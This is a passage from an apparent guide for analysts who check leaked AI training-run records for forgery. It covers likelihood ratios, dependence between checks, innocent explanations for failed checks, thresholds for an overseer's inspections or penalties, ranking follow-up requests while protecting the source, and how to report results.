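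Forensic statisticians disagree about whether personal judgement is good enough for setting a likelihood ratio. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* argues that practitioners should instead estimate the ratio from samples and report how precise the estimate is. Nobody has collected such samples for training records, so the 80%, 60% and 5% can only be judgements, and a checker should present them that way.

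Lund and Iyer (2017) also object, in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, that Bayesian theory describes how one person should update their own beliefs and gives no reason to adopt somebody else's ratio. The ratio of 2.46 depends on the checker's opinion that half of forgers are careful, and an overseer who knows more about the source may disagree. Lund and Iyer recommend showing the range of ratios that different stated assumptions produce. The checker should therefore give the overseer the whole table and let them choose the starting belief as well.

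### Avoid counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios from several checks is correct only if the checks are independent, meaning that once the checker knows whether a record is genuine, one check's result does not help predict another's. The compute check, the GPU-hours and the invoice all use the same chip count, so a forger who picked 16,384 chips and calculated everything else from that number would pass all three. If each check had the pass rates assumed above, multiplying three ratios of 2.46 would raise the chance that the record is genuine to 86%, but the second and third passes might add almost nothing to the 51% from the first.

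Failures can also share a cause. If someone retyping the sample record wrote 6,384 chips instead of 16,384, that one missing digit would make both the MFU (88%) and the price implied by the invoice ($5.13 per GPU-hour) look suspicious.

Checks that share no figures can still be dependent, because the same forger may have prepared for all of them. In the example, 92% of the forgeries that pass one test are careful ones, which are also likely to pass the next. Passing a second, separate test with the same pass rates would raise the chance that the records are genuine from 51% to 60%. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios, as if the tests were independent, would give 72%, which is too high.

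Dependence sometimes makes the combined evidence stronger, so a checker can't correct for it by always discounting. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) calculates how strongly a set of genetic markers indicates that a DNA sample is of Samoan origin. Multiplying the separate ratios gives 163, but the exact calculation, which allows for differences between populations, gives 302.

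*Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which facts affect which pieces of evidence. For a leaked record, a sketch on paper may be enough. The checker would draw arrows from the chip count to the MFU, the GPU-hours, the invoice and the expected electricity use, and could then see that all four depend on one unconfirmed number.

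Evidence from separate parties is more valuable because it relies on fewer shared inputs. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) points out that ten independent pieces of weak evidence can together be as strong as one very strong piece, and that doubt about any one of them matters less. A cloud provider's usage records, a utility's meter readings and a former colleague's account could be combined in this way.

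### Look for innocent causes of a failure

Honest mistakes tend to produce recognisable gaps between figures:

| Cause | What the gap looks like | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Planned figure compared with an actual one | An early document disagrees with a later one | The date of each document and the final figure |
| Rounding | A few per cent, as with 16 million and 16,777,216 tokens | The exact value |
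| Redaction | Missing entries, or dates all shifted by the same amount | A list of what the source removed or changed |
| Partial log or meter reading | A low total, but a normal rate for the part covered | Start and end times, and what the meter covered |
| Unit error | A factor such as 1,000 (MWh and GWh), 24 (days and hours) or 8 (servers and chips) | The original file |
| Copyist's mistake | Correcting one digit repairs several checks | The original notes or a photograph |

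A checker can easily find an innocent explanation that fits the sample record's 9 GWh. A partial meter reading, as suggested earlier, would explain it. So would a unit error in which someone mistook a reading of 32.4 GWh for 32.4 terajoules, which converts to 9 GWh. The credible range of 31 to 44 GWh is so wide that multiplying the recorded figure by anything from about 3.4 to 4.9 would bring it within range. A good explanation should therefore also predict something else that the checker can look up. For example, if the meter covered one hall out of four, its hourly readings should drop whenever the whole run stopped.

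Failing a check is only weak evidence of forgery if genuine records fail it almost as often as forged ones. Suppose 30% of genuine summaries and 40% of forged ones leave out interruptions. The likelihood ratio for a summary that leaves them out is then 0.75, which would lower a 30% probability that the record is genuine only to 24%. The same omission from a raw log would be much stronger evidence of forgery.

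A checker can also be too quick to excuse problems in a record. Stech and Elsässer write that analysts often blame odd findings on collection gaps or processing errors when the real cause is deception. They add that local faults, such as a broken sensor, rarely form a consistent pattern over time and across sources, but a coordinated deception should. So several mistakes that all exaggerate the violation would deserve more suspicion than mistakes in different directions. Neither failed check in the sample record helps the accusation, since a real run would have used more electricity and broken down more often.

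The table of causes is also incomplete, and people tend to forget what a list leaves out. Heuer describes an experiment in which mechanics estimated how often different problems keep a car from starting. Some saw a list of seven categories, including "all other problems", while others saw the same list with three categories removed. The mechanics with the shorter list should have counted the missing cases under "all other problems", but their estimate for that category was higher by only half the necessary amount. A checker should therefore leave some probability for causes that nobody has thought of.

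### Decide how much certainty the next step needs

Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses to ambiguous evidence. An overseer can first ask the developer for clarification, then investigate particular sites or staff more closely, then use more intrusive methods, such as examining the developer's code. In extreme cases, it could demand that the developer switch off its chips during the investigation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow inspections of suspected sites based on "credible information" about dangerous AI activities.

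The probability that justifies each step depends on the cost of getting it wrong:

minimum probability = cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly doing nothing)

If missing a real violation would be nine times as bad as inspecting an innocent developer, a 10% probability is enough to justify an inspection. The sample record, at 11%, would just meet that threshold even though it failed the test. If punishing an innocent developer would be nine times as bad as letting a guilty one go, a penalty requires at least 90%, which no result in the likelihood-ratio table reaches. The overseer should count harm to the source among the possible harms of acting, because an inspection may reveal to the developer that someone has talked.

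### Rank the requests

Stech and Elsässer's software sorts possible observations by likelihood ratio to show analysts which evidence to look for next. A checker can rank follow-up requests the same way. The probabilities below are assumptions about a genuine source and a careful forger. Each request starts from a 50% chance that the record is genuine.

| Request | Good answer if genuine | Good answer if forged | Chance genuine after a good answer | After no good answer | Main risk to the source |
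|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's own records | 75% | 5% | 94% | 21% | The provider warns the developer |
| Checkpoint that passes a re-run | 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% | A very large copy attracts attention |
| Detailed data for a week the checker picks | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% | The source has to open files again |
| Interview on unrecorded details | 70% | 25% | 74% | 29% | Somebody notices the meeting |
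| Records of neighbouring runs | 40% | 15% | 73% | 41% | The source searches outside their own work |

A missing answer is evidence against a source if a genuine one would usually have it. McNaught (2011), in *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, reports that counting missing evidence as well as positive observations improves the detection of deception. But few honest employees could copy a checkpoint, so failing to supply one hardly changes the odds that the source is genuine.

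A checker should usually start with the interview, even though a good answer to some other requests would be worth more. Most genuine sources could answer questions about their work without copying anything. Scher and Thiergart suggest interviewing AI staff in neutral places with guarantees of safety. Baker and colleagues warn that ordinary secure internet connections don't protect someone whose computer has been tampered with or who is on camera. They propose that the developer regularly send many employees to a building the overseer controls, for visits of equal length, so that a visit wouldn't single anyone out.

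Next, the checker can ask which files the source already has, and only then choose a week for detailed data. The checker should pick it at random, so that a forger can't rely on having prepared one convincing stretch. Stech and Elsässer summarise the advice of R. V. Jones, a British wartime intelligence scientist, to examine anomalies through several channels and at finer and coarser resolution, because false data can have a normal average but vary too little. With step times and hourly power readings for one week, the checker can make these comparisons. If the source no longer has that week's data, the checker should weigh the extra evidence against the danger of sending them back for it.

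Records of neighbouring runs let the checker compare loss curves, failure rates and record-keeping habits within one company. Public information often can't replace these records. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found that, for more than 40% of the models it analysed, the training chips couldn't be identified from public sources.

An overseer should use its legal powers to obtain the provider's records and the checkpoint, without involving the source. Asking for all large rentals is safer for the source than asking about one. If 500 people could open the run log but only eight could see the invoice, a question about a bill for exactly $62.9 million would let the developer narrow its search to those eight.

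### Report the result

A short table is enough for most of the report. For the sample record, it would look like this:

| Figures tested | Tolerance | Result | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, steps and batch size | Exact, after rounding | Pass | An exact batch size of 16,777,216 tokens |
| Parameters, tokens, chips and duration | MFU of 20–60% | Pass: 34% | A different chip, number format or token count |
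| Chips, duration and invoice | $1.80–3.00 per GPU-hour | Pass: $2.00, using the same chip count | The provider's copy of the contract |
| Chips, duration and electricity | 31–44 GWh | Fail: 9 GWh | Proof that the meter covered only part of the run |
| Chips, duration and interruptions | About 380–1,000 | Fail: none | A raw log |
| Loss curve | Not set | Not tested | The curve and the learning-rate schedule |

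The checker should set the tolerances before doing the calculations and list the checks that weren't possible. ENFSI also asks for the competing explanations, the background information the examiner relied on, and a warning that new information may change the conclusion.

The conclusion should describe how well the results fit each explanation. On the assumptions above, a failure is between two and five times as probable for a forged record as for a genuine one. How likely the record is to be forged also depends on what the overseer believed beforehand. ENFSI allows examiners to express the ratio in words, but the report should include the numbers because, as Lund and Iyer point out, readers can't multiply their odds by a phrase.

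The report should also make clear which conclusions depend on which documents, in case a document turns out to be false. Heuer describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and received random feedback on their performance. They kept their impressions of their own ability even after the researchers told them the feedback was meaningless. An overseer could likewise go on suspecting a developer after learning that the record behind the suspicion was forged. To guard against this, the checker should recalculate the odds without the discredited document, starting from the belief the overseer held before it arrived.
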